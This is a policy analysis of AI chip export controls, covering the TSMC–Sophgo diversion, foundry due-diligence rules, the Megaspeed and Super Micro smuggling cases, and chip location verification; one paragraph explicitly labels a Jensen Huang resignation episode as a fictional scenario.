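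TSMC evidently treated Sophgo as the real customer. If the reported account is right, that false belief was the only failure. The factory made good dies and delivered them to the company that had ordered them. More reliable equipment would only have given Huawei better dies. A thermostat with a lamp under it fails in the same way, keeping the boiler off because the lamp's heat makes its process model wrong.

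TSMC has since argued that such errors are hard to avoid. Bloomberg Law's *TSMC Warns of Limits of Ability to Keep Its AI Chips* (2025) quotes TSMC's annual report, in which the company wrote that its place in the supply chain "inherently limits its visibility" of who uses its chips. That is true after delivery, but it is a weaker defence here because TSMC already had the files that showed the resemblance to an earlier Huawei chip.

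Lennart Heim of the research organisation RAND estimated that TSMC made nearly three million chips matching the Sophgo design, according to heise online's *TSMC faces billion-dollar US fine for alleged chip deliveries to Huawei*. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC* reports that government officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than two million of the dies and that Huawei had all of them. Huawei's newer Ascend 910C uses two dies, so two million would be enough for about a million processors.

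TSMC stopped shipping to Sophgo and, in October 2024, told the US and Taiwanese authorities that a restricted company might have obtained its chips. The US government blacklisted Sophgo in January 2025. That April, Reuters, citing unnamed sources, reported that TSMC might have to pay $1 billion or more to settle a Commerce Department investigation. The law allows a fine of up to twice the value of the transactions. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC faces $1 billion US fine for making chips for blacklisted Huawei* said the department had not yet taken official action. No settlement or penalty appears to have been made public since.

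None of this recovered the dies. A year after TSMC cut off Sophgo, Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (October 2025) reported that TechInsights had found TSMC dies in several samples of the Ascend 910C. A company with two million dies could assemble 50,000 two-die processors a month for 20 months without receiving another die, so a foundry has to make the right decision about a customer before it ships.

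### The Foundry Due Diligence rule

BIS tried to improve those decisions with BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), usually known as the Foundry Due Diligence rule. It came out in January 2025, three months after TSMC's report to the authorities. Its main effect is to change what a foundry must assume about an unfamiliar chip. The reasoning runs as follows:

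1. The foundry or packaging company asks whether the product is an advanced logic chip, meaning a processor made on a 16/14-nanometre process or a finer one.
2. If it is, the company must presume that the product is a restricted data-centre chip, whatever the customer calls it.
3. The company can overcome the presumption by one of three routes, each of which requires someone to vouch for the chip.
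4. If no route is open, the company needs an export licence.

The November 2026 rule that also restricts remote access to chips closed two of the routes to many designers.

| Route | Who vouches for the chip | What they vouch for | Who can use it since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted designer | A designer with "approved" or "authorised" status | Performance is below the restricted level | Any designer with that status |
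| Packaging by the foundry | The foundry, if it packages the chip outside Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, such as China | The number of transistors | Only designers with no base or ultimate parent in a listed country |
| Approved packager | An outside packaging company that BIS has approved | The number of transistors | Only designers with no base or ultimate parent in a listed country |

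The transistor limit is normally 30 billion for the finished package. According to the law firm ArentFox Schiff, it rises to 35 billion for exports in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029 for chips without high-bandwidth memory (the fast stacked memory that AI processors use). A foundry or packager can check a transistor count without relying on what the designer says the chip is for. But the count is only a rough guide to a chip's purpose and does not identify the buyer.

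The trusted-designer route deals more directly with identity. A designer becomes "approved" by applying to BIS. "Authorised" status is more provisional, and a designer that wants it must give the foundry information, including a form on vetting the chip's end users. The foundry passes this information to BIS, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini explains. For now, a designer can be authorised by meeting the criteria alone. After 31 December 2026, it must also have applied for approval, and the status will last only 180 days. BIS (2026) postponed this deadline from April.

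The forms let BIS compare a foundry's information about a chip designer with its own, which it could not do in the Sophgo case. BIS may know something about a designer that TSMC does not, but the comparison helps only if BIS reads the forms and acts on them. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* lists direct oversight of designers and packagers as one of the rule's two purposes, alongside correct classification of the chips.

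For over a year, it was unclear whether foundries had to follow the rule. In May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce a separate Biden-era regulation, the AI Diffusion Rule. The chairman of the House Select Committee on China wrote to BIS in August 2026 that this announcement had left the status of the foundry rule uncertain. Companies could not be sure whether a foundry might export unpackaged dies to a non-approved designer outside China without the checks. A rule that companies can reasonably read in two ways is a poor control action, even if its text is sound.

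The November rule restored and tightened the checks. It took effect on 19 November 2026, and BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Korean journalist 이 (2026) reports in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* that the two transistor-count routes are now closed to designers based in, or with an ultimate parent in, China, Russia and other countries of concern, or Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. The aim is to stop Chinese-funded shell companies in Southeast Asia from ordering AI chips divided up to stay under the transistor limit.

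Under the January 2025 version of the rule, TSMC could have made a chip without a licence for a designer in Sophgo's 2024 position if the finished package had few enough transistors. Under the November version, TSMC needs a licence unless the designer is approved or authorised. The remaining weakness is concealed ownership. A shell company in Japan with a hidden Chinese parent should lose access to the transistor-count routes, but the foundry will close them only if it discovers the parent. The foundry's process model is still the weak point, though for fewer customers.

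The stricter presumption also covers harmless chips. The 16- and 14-nanometre processes are about a decade old, and designers use them for chips in phones, televisions and cars. TSMC has reportedly paused shipments to Chinese designers while they show that their chips comply (Morales, 2026, *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers after U.S. export rules*). Foundries can no longer accept a customer's own specifications as proof of what a chip can do. If the pause lasts, ordinary electronics companies will bear much of the burden of a rule aimed at AI chips.

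### Orders from several governments

TSMC answers to Taiwan, where it is based, and to the United States, whose export rules cover its Taiwanese factories. It reported the suspected diversion to both governments. Its Nanjing factory also places it under China's jurisdiction. In its *2024 Annual Report*, TSMC warned that the United States might end the authorisation that let the factory receive American equipment without separate licences.

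The Dutch government licenses ASML's exports and rejects American attempts to direct them. Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the MATCH Act, a US bill, "extremely unwise" in early December, according to People's Daily's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026). People's Daily is Chinese state media and has an interest in stressing the dispute. It also quotes Foreign Minister Tom Berendsen, who wants the Netherlands to make its own decisions, and EU trade commissioner Maros Sefcovic, who has serious concerns about the bill. Members of the Dutch parliament support the government, and some have called for protective measures at the European level.

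ASML can satisfy both the Dutch and American governments by following the stricter rule, because Dutch permission to sell a machine does not oblige ASML to sell it. It would face contradictory orders if the Netherlands or the EU forbade it to comply with the American rule, or if a court ordered it to honour a service contract that the rule prohibited. The calls for European protection make such a ban on compliance possible, though none is in force against the MATCH Act.

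More immediately, disagreement gives Chinese chipmakers time to stockpile. The bill's 150-day period for allies would start only after it became law, but Chinese chipmakers have known about the bill since April and have had good reason to order machines and spare parts early. They would have had less time to do this if the two governments had agreed before announcing anything.

ASML's commercial goal also conflicts with the American government's goal. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts the potential lost sales at up to $9 billion. A toolmaker that could lose that much is unlikely to go beyond what the law requires, so the goal of oversight has to come almost entirely from governments.

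### Chinese chipmaking outside the structure

ASML also argues that the bill's ban would speed up the development of Chinese chipmaking machines and so defeat its own purpose. If Chinese factories come to rely on domestic tools, ASML will no longer be able to restrict them by withholding its machines, and Chinese chip designers will need TSMC less. AI chips would then come from a supply chain over which none of the companies in the control structure had authority.

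ASML has an obvious interest in this argument, but it is plausible that a customer who expects to lose a supplier will look for another. China is already working on its own lithography machines, according to TrendForce's *U.S. May Push Near-Total ASML China Ban on DUV Sales and Servicing* (2026). That effort began under the existing partial controls, but China might well have pursued it without any controls, and nobody can measure how much of it they caused.

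China's current capacity to make AI chips looks small, although none of the available measures directly counts the AI chips made there. SMIC has a little over 5% of foundry revenue, according to TrendForce, and Chinese companies have a little over 5% of AI compute, according to Epoch AI. That compute includes imported chips, so the Chinese-made share is probably smaller. Both figures could change quickly if SMIC expanded its 7-nanometre-class production.

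The TechInsights teardowns offer some evidence that the controls work. Three years after the first broad US restrictions, at least some of Huawei's leading processors still contained dies from TSMC and older memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Huawei would have had less reason to use foreign dies if domestic ones had been as good and as plentiful. But those dies came from a stockpile, so they are better evidence of what Huawei lacked when it acquired them than of what SMIC can make now.

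The two sides are partly arguing about different periods. Over the next few years, restrictions on machines and foundry services probably limit Chinese output. Over a decade or more, they may also lead Chinese factories to stop needing foreign suppliers sooner. A government that thinks the next few years of AI development are decisive could reasonably accept that tradeoff. One planning for a longer contest has more reason to keep Chinese factories dependent on ASML.

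Whether a Chinese factory belongs inside the boundary of the control structure depends on whether it still needs a foreign supplier. SMIC's ASML-equipped lines belong inside as long as they depend on parts and service that ASML can withhold. A factory that runs entirely on Chinese tools is an outside source of chips that the suppliers in the model cannot stop.

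## Export compliance and chip smuggling

After TSMC makes AI chips for Nvidia, export compliance has to keep them from barred users. The chips may pass through several companies before anyone uses them, and each seller has to judge whether the next buyer is telling the truth about where the chips will end up.

### One chip from Nvidia to a data centre

Suppose Nvidia sells a restricted chip to a server maker. The server maker installs it in a machine with seven other chips and sells the machine to a reseller, who has promised it to a data centre in Malaysia.

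Nvidia decides whether to make the first sale, to a server maker it has probably dealt with for years, so the main risk lies with the server maker's own customers. Nvidia can ask who they are before it supplies the chips, but afterwards it depends largely on its partners' sales reports. This information can be incomplete. Stanciuc (2026), in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*, relays Bloomberg's finding that Nvidia gave US officials a count of its hardware partners' chip sales to Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company, that was 50,000 chips too low. The error was in a record of sales, so it does not mean that 50,000 chips went to China.

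The server maker decides whether to make the second sale, to the reseller. Its compliance staff can check who owns the reseller, whether the reseller can pay for so many machines, and whether the data centre exists and has enough electricity. Some schemes should fail even a simple check. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes a Florida prosecution in which the alleged buyer, Janford Realtor, had never completed a property deal. After delivery, the server maker may receive repair claims or send someone to inspect the machines.

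The reseller decides whether to make the final sale and knows the most about where the chips are really going. It often has the least to lose, because a small trading company can close and reopen under another name. Export officials may not notice anything wrong. EconoTimes describes a Los Angeles case in which the shipments were labelled for Malaysia or Singapore and the paperwork looked valid when they left the United States. Prosecutors say neither destination required a licence at the time.

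At every step, the seller relies on the buyer, who may be lying, for information about where the chips are going and for later updates. Feedback in this part of the control structure therefore passes through the people the controls are meant to restrain.

US export regulations partly allow for this by defining knowledge broadly. A seller "knows" about a diversion if it is aware of a high probability of one, and investigators can infer that awareness from deliberate avoidance of the facts, so refusing to ask questions is no defence. The standard is harder to apply when the evidence is spread across several companies. For example, the server maker may know that an order is oddly large and the reseller's landlord that the warehouse is empty, but neither fact proves much alone.

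### The Megaspeed case

In October 2023, the Commerce Department tightened its controls to block AI chip sales to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated. Three weeks later, Megaspeed passed from a holding company owned by Alice Huang, a Megaspeed executive, to a newly registered company in Singapore. Four days after that, Nvidia certified Megaspeed as a cloud partner. The New York Times reported this sequence, and Chris McGuire repeats it in his article for the Council on Foreign Relations.

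McGuire writes that Megaspeed then had no customers and no experience running data centres. It ended 2023 with $5.7 million in cash and $33 million in assets. It still won a commitment from the Chinese company Alibaba to be its main customer, and raised billions of dollars to buy chips. Because Megaspeed was nominally Singaporean, its suppliers shipped to it without a licence. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request* (2026) reports that Megaspeed has acquired more than 136,000 Nvidia GPUs since 2023, for $4.6 billion to $4.8 billion.

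These facts are suspicious, but they don't show that any chip went to China. New cloud companies often borrow heavily against a contract with one large customer. Megaspeed could also have served Alibaba from data centres in Southeast Asia, and until November 2026 the rules did not clearly forbid such rentals. A careful seller would still have wanted to know who was behind the new Singapore owner.

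The government's account comes from a joint statement by the Departments of Commerce and Justice (2026). Commerce's investigation was already under way when Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025. That same month, BIS agents and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed in person and interviewed Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over the criminal side of the investigation.

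Megaspeed apparently kept receiving chips. Malaysian trade records show that it imported at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 chips in November 2025, worth about $787 million, according to the Bloomberg report that Stanciuc summarises. McGuire suggests these chips may have come from Aivres, the US affiliate of Inspur, a Chinese server maker on the Entity List. Aivres had been one of Megaspeed's main suppliers. US rules don't stop companies from selling AI chips to a Chinese-owned firm inside the United States, so Aivres could obtain them without a licence.

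Nvidia has given several accounts of its dealings with Megaspeed. In mid-November 2025, it told Bloomberg that its inventory checks had found everything in place and that the US government, when asked, had said Nvidia did not need to cut Megaspeed off. In December, it said it had found the missing hardware in additional warehouses. Two of the eight data-centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited told Bloomberg that they had no Megaspeed equipment, and Nvidia declined to comment. A year later, a spokesman told The Wall Street Journal that the June 2025 ban had never lapsed, although the Commerce Department had since let Nvidia send Megaspeed parts and replacements. Megaspeed was still an official Nvidia cloud partner at that point.

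These accounts do not strictly contradict one another, since Nvidia could have stopped its own sales in June and still have been told that the law did not require it to. But in November Nvidia was vouching for the inventory of a customer it had banned in June, which is hard to explain if the ban reflected serious suspicion.

On 23 November 2026, Commerce moved to add Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List. BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion in the filing, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). That judgement about risk does not require proof that Megaspeed diverted anything.

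In the fictional scenario [title], Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia's chief executive in mid-November after acknowledging a relationship with Alice Huang, whom US officials suspect of ties to Chinese intelligence. China denies that she was involved in espionage. Nvidia's board reinstates him within two weeks, after President Trump intervenes, and he testifies to Congress in the first week of December.

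Hanson (2026), in *Jensen Huang shifts Megaspeed defense ahead of Senate testimony*, compares the written statements that Huang gave the House on 1 December and the Senate on 3 December. Huang told the House that to the best of his knowledge Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China, but told the Senate only that he "did not believe" it was doing so. Evidence of diversion could prove the House statement mistaken but might leave the Senate statement true. The Senate version also dropped an explicit assurance that Nvidia had complied with export law, although Huang maintained at the hearing that it had.

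| Question | Reported or alleged | Admitted | Denied or unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did Megaspeed send chips to China? | US officials suspect that it did | Huang accepts that people have smuggled Nvidia chips into China, but has not said that Megaspeed did | Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and faced no public charges as of 1 December 2026 |
| Did Nvidia know? | Representative Brian Mast, who questioned Huang, accuses him of "willful blindness" | Huang says he probably became aware around 2025 that smuggling was possible | Huang denies that Nvidia sold restricted chips to anyone it believed was diverting them |
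| Did Megaspeed receive chips after June 2025? | Bloomberg found imports of 17,544 chips in Malaysian records | Nvidia says it sent parts and replacements with Commerce's permission | Nvidia says its ban stayed in force, and the source of the imported chips remains unconfirmed |

Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, answered House investigators' questions on 2 December. Mast said afterwards that Teter's account did not match Huang's, and that he believed Teter more. Congress is also examining what the government did. The Senate Banking Committee has authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick if he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December, Mollman and Feldman report. One Republican senator wants to see the letters Commerce sent to Nvidia, which would help show what warnings the company had, according to Gioino.

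### Why one company's refusal was not enough

Nvidia's "no sell" list binds only Nvidia. If Megaspeed could buy the same chips from a server maker or another cloud company, the ban would delay its purchases and perhaps make them more expensive, but it would not stop them.

A bad buyer who can approach many sellers is likely to find one that will sell, even if each seller screens well. Suppose each seller has a 90% chance of recognising the buyer and refusing the sale, and the sellers judge independently. The chance that all of them refuse is about 35% with ten sellers (0.9 to the tenth power) and 12% with 20. Better screening at any single company changes these figures very little, but sharing the names of refused buyers changes them a lot, because the first seller to spot the problem warns the rest.

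The Entity List does this with the force of law. Nvidia's list acts on only one arrow in the control diagram, while the Entity List acts on all of them. But BIS did not list Megaspeed until 17 months after its agents had inspected the company in person. Investigators may have wanted to build a criminal case first, and a listing on thin evidence would have been unfair to the company. In the meantime, other sellers had no official instruction to stop selling to it, including in the month when the GB300 chips reportedly arrived.

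Nvidia also had a stronger option than refusing its own sales. As the source of all new Nvidia chips, it could have told its partners that it would stop supplying any of them that sold to Megaspeed. According to McGuire, Huang told senators that he could not be held accountable for which companies his customers sold to. The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026) reports that he blamed a "very complicated" supply chain. The supply chain is complex, and Nvidia can't track every server, but it doesn't need to in order to put pressure on its partners. They depend on it for scarce chips, which gives it more power over them than an ordinary wholesaler would have.

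### A false count at Super Micro

Nvidia may have known too little in the Megaspeed case, while the seller's compliance team in the Super Micro case received information that prosecutors say was false.

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three men with conspiring to divert Super Micro servers to China. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded the company and sat on its board, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang ran its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes the alleged route. Liaw and Chang had a company in Southeast Asia order the servers as if for its own use. Super Micro shipped them through Taiwan to the buyer, which had them repacked and sent on to China. Super Micro's staff approved the orders on the basis of false documents.

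In an August 2025 check, the compliance team recorded 2,107 servers at the buyer's storage site, according to EconoTimes. At the usual eight chips per server, that would be nearly 17,000 chips. Prosecutors say the machines were non-working stand-ins and that the real servers had already gone to China.

The audit counted objects that looked like servers, but the compliance team needed to know how many working servers were still there. The two numbers are normally the same, so the count is a reasonable check on an honest buyer, but it is much weaker against someone who knows what the auditor will look for. An engineer would call this a sensor that reads normally while the process is out of control, which is more dangerous than a missing sensor because the controller has a reason to stop worrying.

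The government's inspection was open to the same deception. According to the Justice Department, the conspirators later used some of the same stand-ins to prepare for a Commerce Department visit. If a buyer can stage both inspections in the same way, the second adds little evidence. A different kind of evidence, such as a signal from the working chip, would add more.

Sun, one of the three defendants, pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to break export controls (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027, and Chang has not appeared. The allegations against both remain unproven. Super Micro is not a defendant, and it said in August that its current senior leaders had not known about the scheme.

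If those allegations are true, the control structure inside Super Micro also broke down, because a board member responsible for developing new business was working to deceive the compliance team that was supposed to restrain the sales operation. A diagram that represents the server maker as a single box would not show this internal failure.

In a related case in Taiwan, prosecutors in Keelung indicted nine people in August 2026 and allege that 74 of 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips entered China. Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026) quotes an Ars Technica report that the nine include a senior manager at Nvidia and two Super Micro employees. These are also accusations, but they concern the same weakness, because an insider can tell a buyer what answers the company expects.

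### How many chips reached China

Senators repeatedly asked Huang how many chips Megaspeed had received, and McGuire calls his answers evasive. Without complete figures from sellers, outsiders have to make estimates from partial information.

In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because the evidence consists largely of scattered reports about individual deals, and nobody knows what fraction of the trade those deals represent.

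Court cases give a rough minimum for the number of chips smuggled. Prosecutors usually state values in dollars, so estimating the number of chips requires a price per chip. Megaspeed's reported purchases work out at about $34,000 per GPU, and its later GB300 imports at about $45,000.

| Alleged shipments | Value | Approximate chips at $34,000–45,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| Super Micro servers diverted, late April to mid-May 2025 | At least $510 million | 11,000–15,000 |
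| All Super Micro servers the buyer ordered, 2024–2025 | $2.5 billion | 56,000–74,000 |
| Servers in an October 2026 California case | More than $300 million | 7,000–9,000 |

The second row includes the first. If the allegations are true, the first and third rows total at least about 18,000 chips. The second and third total as many as 83,000 if the buyer kept none of its servers. The California figure comes from the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026), which announced the arrest of a technology company's owner. The prices are rough because they mix chip generations and may include other server parts.

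These totals leave out smugglers whom investigators have missed. Megaspeed's 136,000 GPUs don't belong in them, because that figure counts purchases and nobody has proved that any of those chips reached China. If all of them did, one company would account for about as many chips as Grunewald and Fist's middle estimate for all of 2024. Low and high estimates of smuggling therefore depend heavily on the outcome of one investigation.

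### BIS's resources and the five-country licence

BIS has few resources to supervise this trade. Its entire budget, including licensing and enforcement, was about $191 million in fiscal 2025, while the buyer in the Super Micro case ordered servers worth 13 times that amount.

In their joint statement, the two departments report 17 defendants charged in six smuggling investigations under the Trump administration and, across all export-control cases, an eighteen-fold rise in monetary penalties compared with the Biden administration. In one of the Justice Department's smaller cases, described in *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged*, prosecutors allege that three people sought millions of dollars' worth of chips from a California company to send to China through Thailand. Prosecutions may deter future smugglers, but most begin after the chips have left and they rarely bring any back,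 so they work slowly as a control on compute.

The November 2026 rule that tightened the foundry checks also moves some export decisions to before shipment. The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, where BIS considers the risk of diversion higher than normal. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting other officials. Morrison Foerster notes that the rule also covers transfers within the five countries and gives some shipments already in transit a 30-day grace period.

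Sellers do not need the licence for chips going to a company that is headquartered in the United States, or whose ultimate parent is, provided they report the transaction. This exemption spares BIS from reviewing every American hyperscaler's data centre in Malaysia. It also leaves sellers to decide which buyers qualify. That can depend on who owns the buyer, the same question that made Megaspeed hard to judge.

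Under this rule, Megaspeed's purchases would have needed BIS's approval from the start, regardless of its suppliers' view of the company. Nvidia and the server makers would have been closer to actuators than controllers for those sales. Aivres would also have needed a licence for a later sale to Megaspeed in Malaysia. Nvidia would still not have needed one for its earlier sale to Aivres inside the United States, because that sale was not an export.

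The rule should therefore make the Southeast Asian route harder, but smugglers can still try a country that is not on the list or lie in a licence application, as they did in their sales paperwork. BIS can check applications against its own information, as it can with the foundry forms, but it will need enough staff. If it approves applications without much scrutiny, false end-user certificates will get through, but examining every application closely could delay ordinary buyers for months.

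Responsibility within the government is also less clear than the diagram suggests. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. But BIS enforces it and will be the first to see how it works in practice.

The five countries will also affect the result, because BIS needs their help to inspect buildings on their territory. The Singapore government says that it does not condone companies using their links with Singapore to break other countries' laws, and that it is discussing the rule with US authorities (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*). BIS has warned of import restrictions and other penalties for countries that tolerate evasion. These threats may lead to more inspections, but they could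 also discourage the voluntary cooperation that got BIS agents into Megaspeed in June 2025.

The AI OVERWATCH Act, a bill in Congress, would codify restrictions on direct sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months. This would stop the administration from relaxing them, as it has relaxed those on the older H200. The bill had not passed by 5 December 2026, though McGuire expected it to by the end of the year. It would do little directly about smuggling, since smugglers don't apply for licences, and a firmer ban could raise the price they can charge.

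### Enforcement by companies that profit from sales

McGuire's main criticism is that the hearings showed the risks of "outsourcing export control enforcement to private companies". Under the current system, the company selling the chips decides whether its customer looks suspicious, even though it earns money from the sale and the harm from a diverted chip falls mostly on other people.

A seller's temptation to break export rules depends on the chance of punishment. Suppose a seller would make $6 million on a $10 million order. The maximum fine, at twice the value of the transaction, would be $20 million. If the seller cares only about money, the sale is worth making whenever the chance of paying that fine is below 30%. Prison sentences, lost export privileges and a damaged reputation lower that threshold, while a smaller fine or a long delay before it arrives raises it.

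The argument is weaker when chips are scarce, at least for Nvidia. When customers are queuing, a seller that refuses one buyer can sell to the next and lose almost nothing, so revenue from the individual sale does not fully explain why Nvidia certified Megaspeed so quickly. The incentive to approve a buyer is stronger for a reseller with one large order, or for a salesperson whose bonus depends on the sale. It will grow stronger for Nvidia if demand falls.

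Huang first responded by defending what Nvidia had believed about its customers, then added in his Senate statement that no company can stop smuggling alone. Megaspeed's continued imports after June 2025 support him, if Nvidia's account of its own ban is true. But this doesn't address McGuire's other question, whether Nvidia overlooked warning signs when it approved Megaspeed in 2023. Nvidia could have asked on its own who the new owners were and how a company with $5.7 million in cash would pay for its chips.

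Huang's argument also counts against leaving compliance to companies. If no firm can stop smuggling alone, the government has to combine records from all sellers and issue orders that bind them all, which no firm can do. On this point Huang and McGuire are closer than the hearings suggested, since McGuire wants investigators to work with Nvidia and all its customers to establish how many chips went to which data centres.

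"Outsourcing" still only partly describes what happened with Megaspeed. The government had been investigating the company since 2024, inspected it in June 2025 and, according to Nvidia, said that Nvidia did not have to cut it off. The government could have listed Megaspeed at any time but did not do so until November 2026. Senator Elizabeth Warren made a similar point at the hearing, asking both how Nvidia had put security at risk and "why our government let him do that", according to Hendrix's transcript. The evidence so far suggests that Nvidia screened Megaspeed poorly in 2023 and that BIS was slow to act on what it learned later. More government enforcement would have helped with the poor screening only if BIS had moved faster than it did on that later information.

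Every export-control system depends on sellers, because they see orders, payments and repair requests long before an inspector does. Regulators must choose which decisions to leave to them. A licence requirement for risky destinations takes the final decision away from the seller but still lets regulators use the seller's information. Penalties for failing to report warning signs would give sellers some reason to share that information.

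On 17 November 2026, Nvidia's board announced a committee to oversee national security and export controls. On 30 November, the company announced a wider compliance programme that includes two new executive posts. The chief security officer will now report directly to Huang, according to Hanson, and a new compliance officer will report to both Huang and the board, according to EconoTimes. Nvidia will also make more use of Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring tool it introduced in 2025.

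The board committee and the compliance officer's second reporting line are probably the most useful of these changes, because they let someone inside Nvidia raise a concern about a customer without going through the chief executive. That matters when the chief executive has had a personal relationship with one of the customer's executives. Having the security chief report to Huang gives security more standing, but it also makes Huang's judgement more important. Super Micro's experience suggests judging all the new posts by whether their holders can stop an order that senior sales staff want, and can check the buyer without relying on arrangements made by those staff.

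### Four unsafe control actions for a chip seller

STPA's four kinds of unsafe control action cover most of the failures in these cases. The last column gives the nearest real example and its legal or factual status, since several of these examples rest on allegations.

| Kind | What the seller does | False belief or missing feedback behind it | Nearest example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing when needed | Does not hold an order when the buyer's ownership or finances don't fit its story | The seller treats a Singapore registration as proof of who controls the buyer | Nvidia's reported approval of Megaspeed in November 2023; Megaspeed denies wrongdoing |
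| Given when it causes a hazard | Approves a shipment to a buyer that will send it on to a barred user | The seller believes false papers or a staged inspection | Super Micro's orders for its Southeast Asian buyer; Sun has pleaded guilty and Liaw denies the charges |
| Too early, too late or out of order | Blocks a customer only after it has received a large number of chips | Warnings reach the seller late, or it waits for the government to act first | Nvidia's "no sell" listing of June 2025; no court has found that Megaspeed diverted chips |
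| Stopped too soon or applied too long | Ends its stock check before it has found all the machines, or keeps blocking a buyer that investigators have cleared | The seller takes a clean result at some sites as proof for the rest | Nvidia's assurance of November 2025 that everything was in place, followed by further warehouse checks in December; Bloomberg reported both |

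## Checking where chips are after sale

After a seller ships a chip, it relies mostly on the buyer for information about where the chip is. BIS has records of what companies exported, but not of what each data centre now holds. To restore feedback about where chips are, inspectors could visit buyers, officials could keep a register of chips and their owners, or the chips could supply evidence of their location.

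### Inspections and chip registries

BIS already sends staff abroad for end-use checks, in which they visit sites to see whether exported goods are at the locations listed in the paperwork. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) rates on-site inspections as highly effective but too costly for routine use. Inspectors also need a list of the serial numbers that should be at each site. BIS's export filings combine past shipments into totals, and its general record-keeping rules do not require buyers to keep inventory logs.

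A correct list isn't enough if the seller's auditors or BIS can be shown dummy servers, as prosecutors allege happened in the Super Micro case. Avellar and Grunewald want inspectors to test whether machines work and check the identity of whoever shows them around. Live video costs less than a visit, but a buyer could fake the footage with AI. An auditor can make faking it harder by telling the person with the camera where to go and which racks to open.

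A cheaper option is to require owners to send in a few chips. BIS would pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate, which should be too short to fetch a chip from another country. If a buyer has diverted 20% of its chips, one request has a 20% chance of picking a missing chip, and ten requests have an 89% chance of picking at least one (1 − 0.8^10). Owners already remove faulty chips, and Avellar and Grunewald cite a US supercomputing centre that replaced about 0.45% of its 1,056 GPUs a year. Embassies would need secure storage and staff who can spot a swapped serial number.

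Random requests need a registry that records each chip's identity, owner and intended site. Mobile networks use a similar system to block stolen phones. The registry would be hard to keep correct after a resale. *Tracking AI Chips*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, recommends that a single organisation remain responsible for knowing where each chip should be, however often it changes hands. But foreign resellers would have to report their sales, and if their reports were false, the registry would be another false process model.

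### How a chip's reply limits its distance

GPS is a poor way to locate a smuggled chip. The signals may not reach the inside of a data centre, and researchers have faked them with about $200 of equipment, according to IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*. IAPS, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, prefers to time messages between the chip and trusted servers in known places, which it calls landmarks. The test has four steps:

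1. The landmark sends the chip a signed message containing a new random number, and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key that its maker stored in it, and replies.
3. The landmark stops the clock and checks the chip's signature.
4. The landmark converts the round-trip time into a maximum distance.

The random number prevents the owner from preparing a reply in advance, and the key prevents another computer from replying in the chip's place. Light travels about 300 km per millisecond and no signal is faster. Since the message has to go out and back:

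maximum distance = round-trip time × speed of light ÷ 2

Signals can't travel faster than light, so a chip that replies to a server can be at most about 150 km away for each millisecond of round trip. A reply after 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 km of the server. An owner can delay the reply, but that only makes the chip look farther away.

The test can show that a chip is near a landmark but not that it is far from one, because a busy network can slow the reply from even a chip in the next building to 10 milliseconds. This is enough for export controls if the chip is so close to a landmark in a permitted country that it can't be in a barred one.

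Real networks add delays that make the chip seem farther from the landmark than it is. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, cables take detours, and equipment along the route holds messages in queues. If the chip takes 4 milliseconds to sign its reply, that adds 600 km to the distance limit. Some routes are very indirect. IAPS gives an average round trip of about 356 milliseconds between Seoul and Shanghai, slightly longer than the average between Seoul and Bratislava, although Bratislava is about nine times as far from Seoul.

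IAPS also works through an example with a landmark in Osaka, using measured times between data centres. The table includes the limits at the full speed of light as well.

| Chip's location | Round trip to Osaka | Maximum distance at fibre speed | Maximum distance at light speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo | 9.3 ms | 933 km | About 1,400 km |
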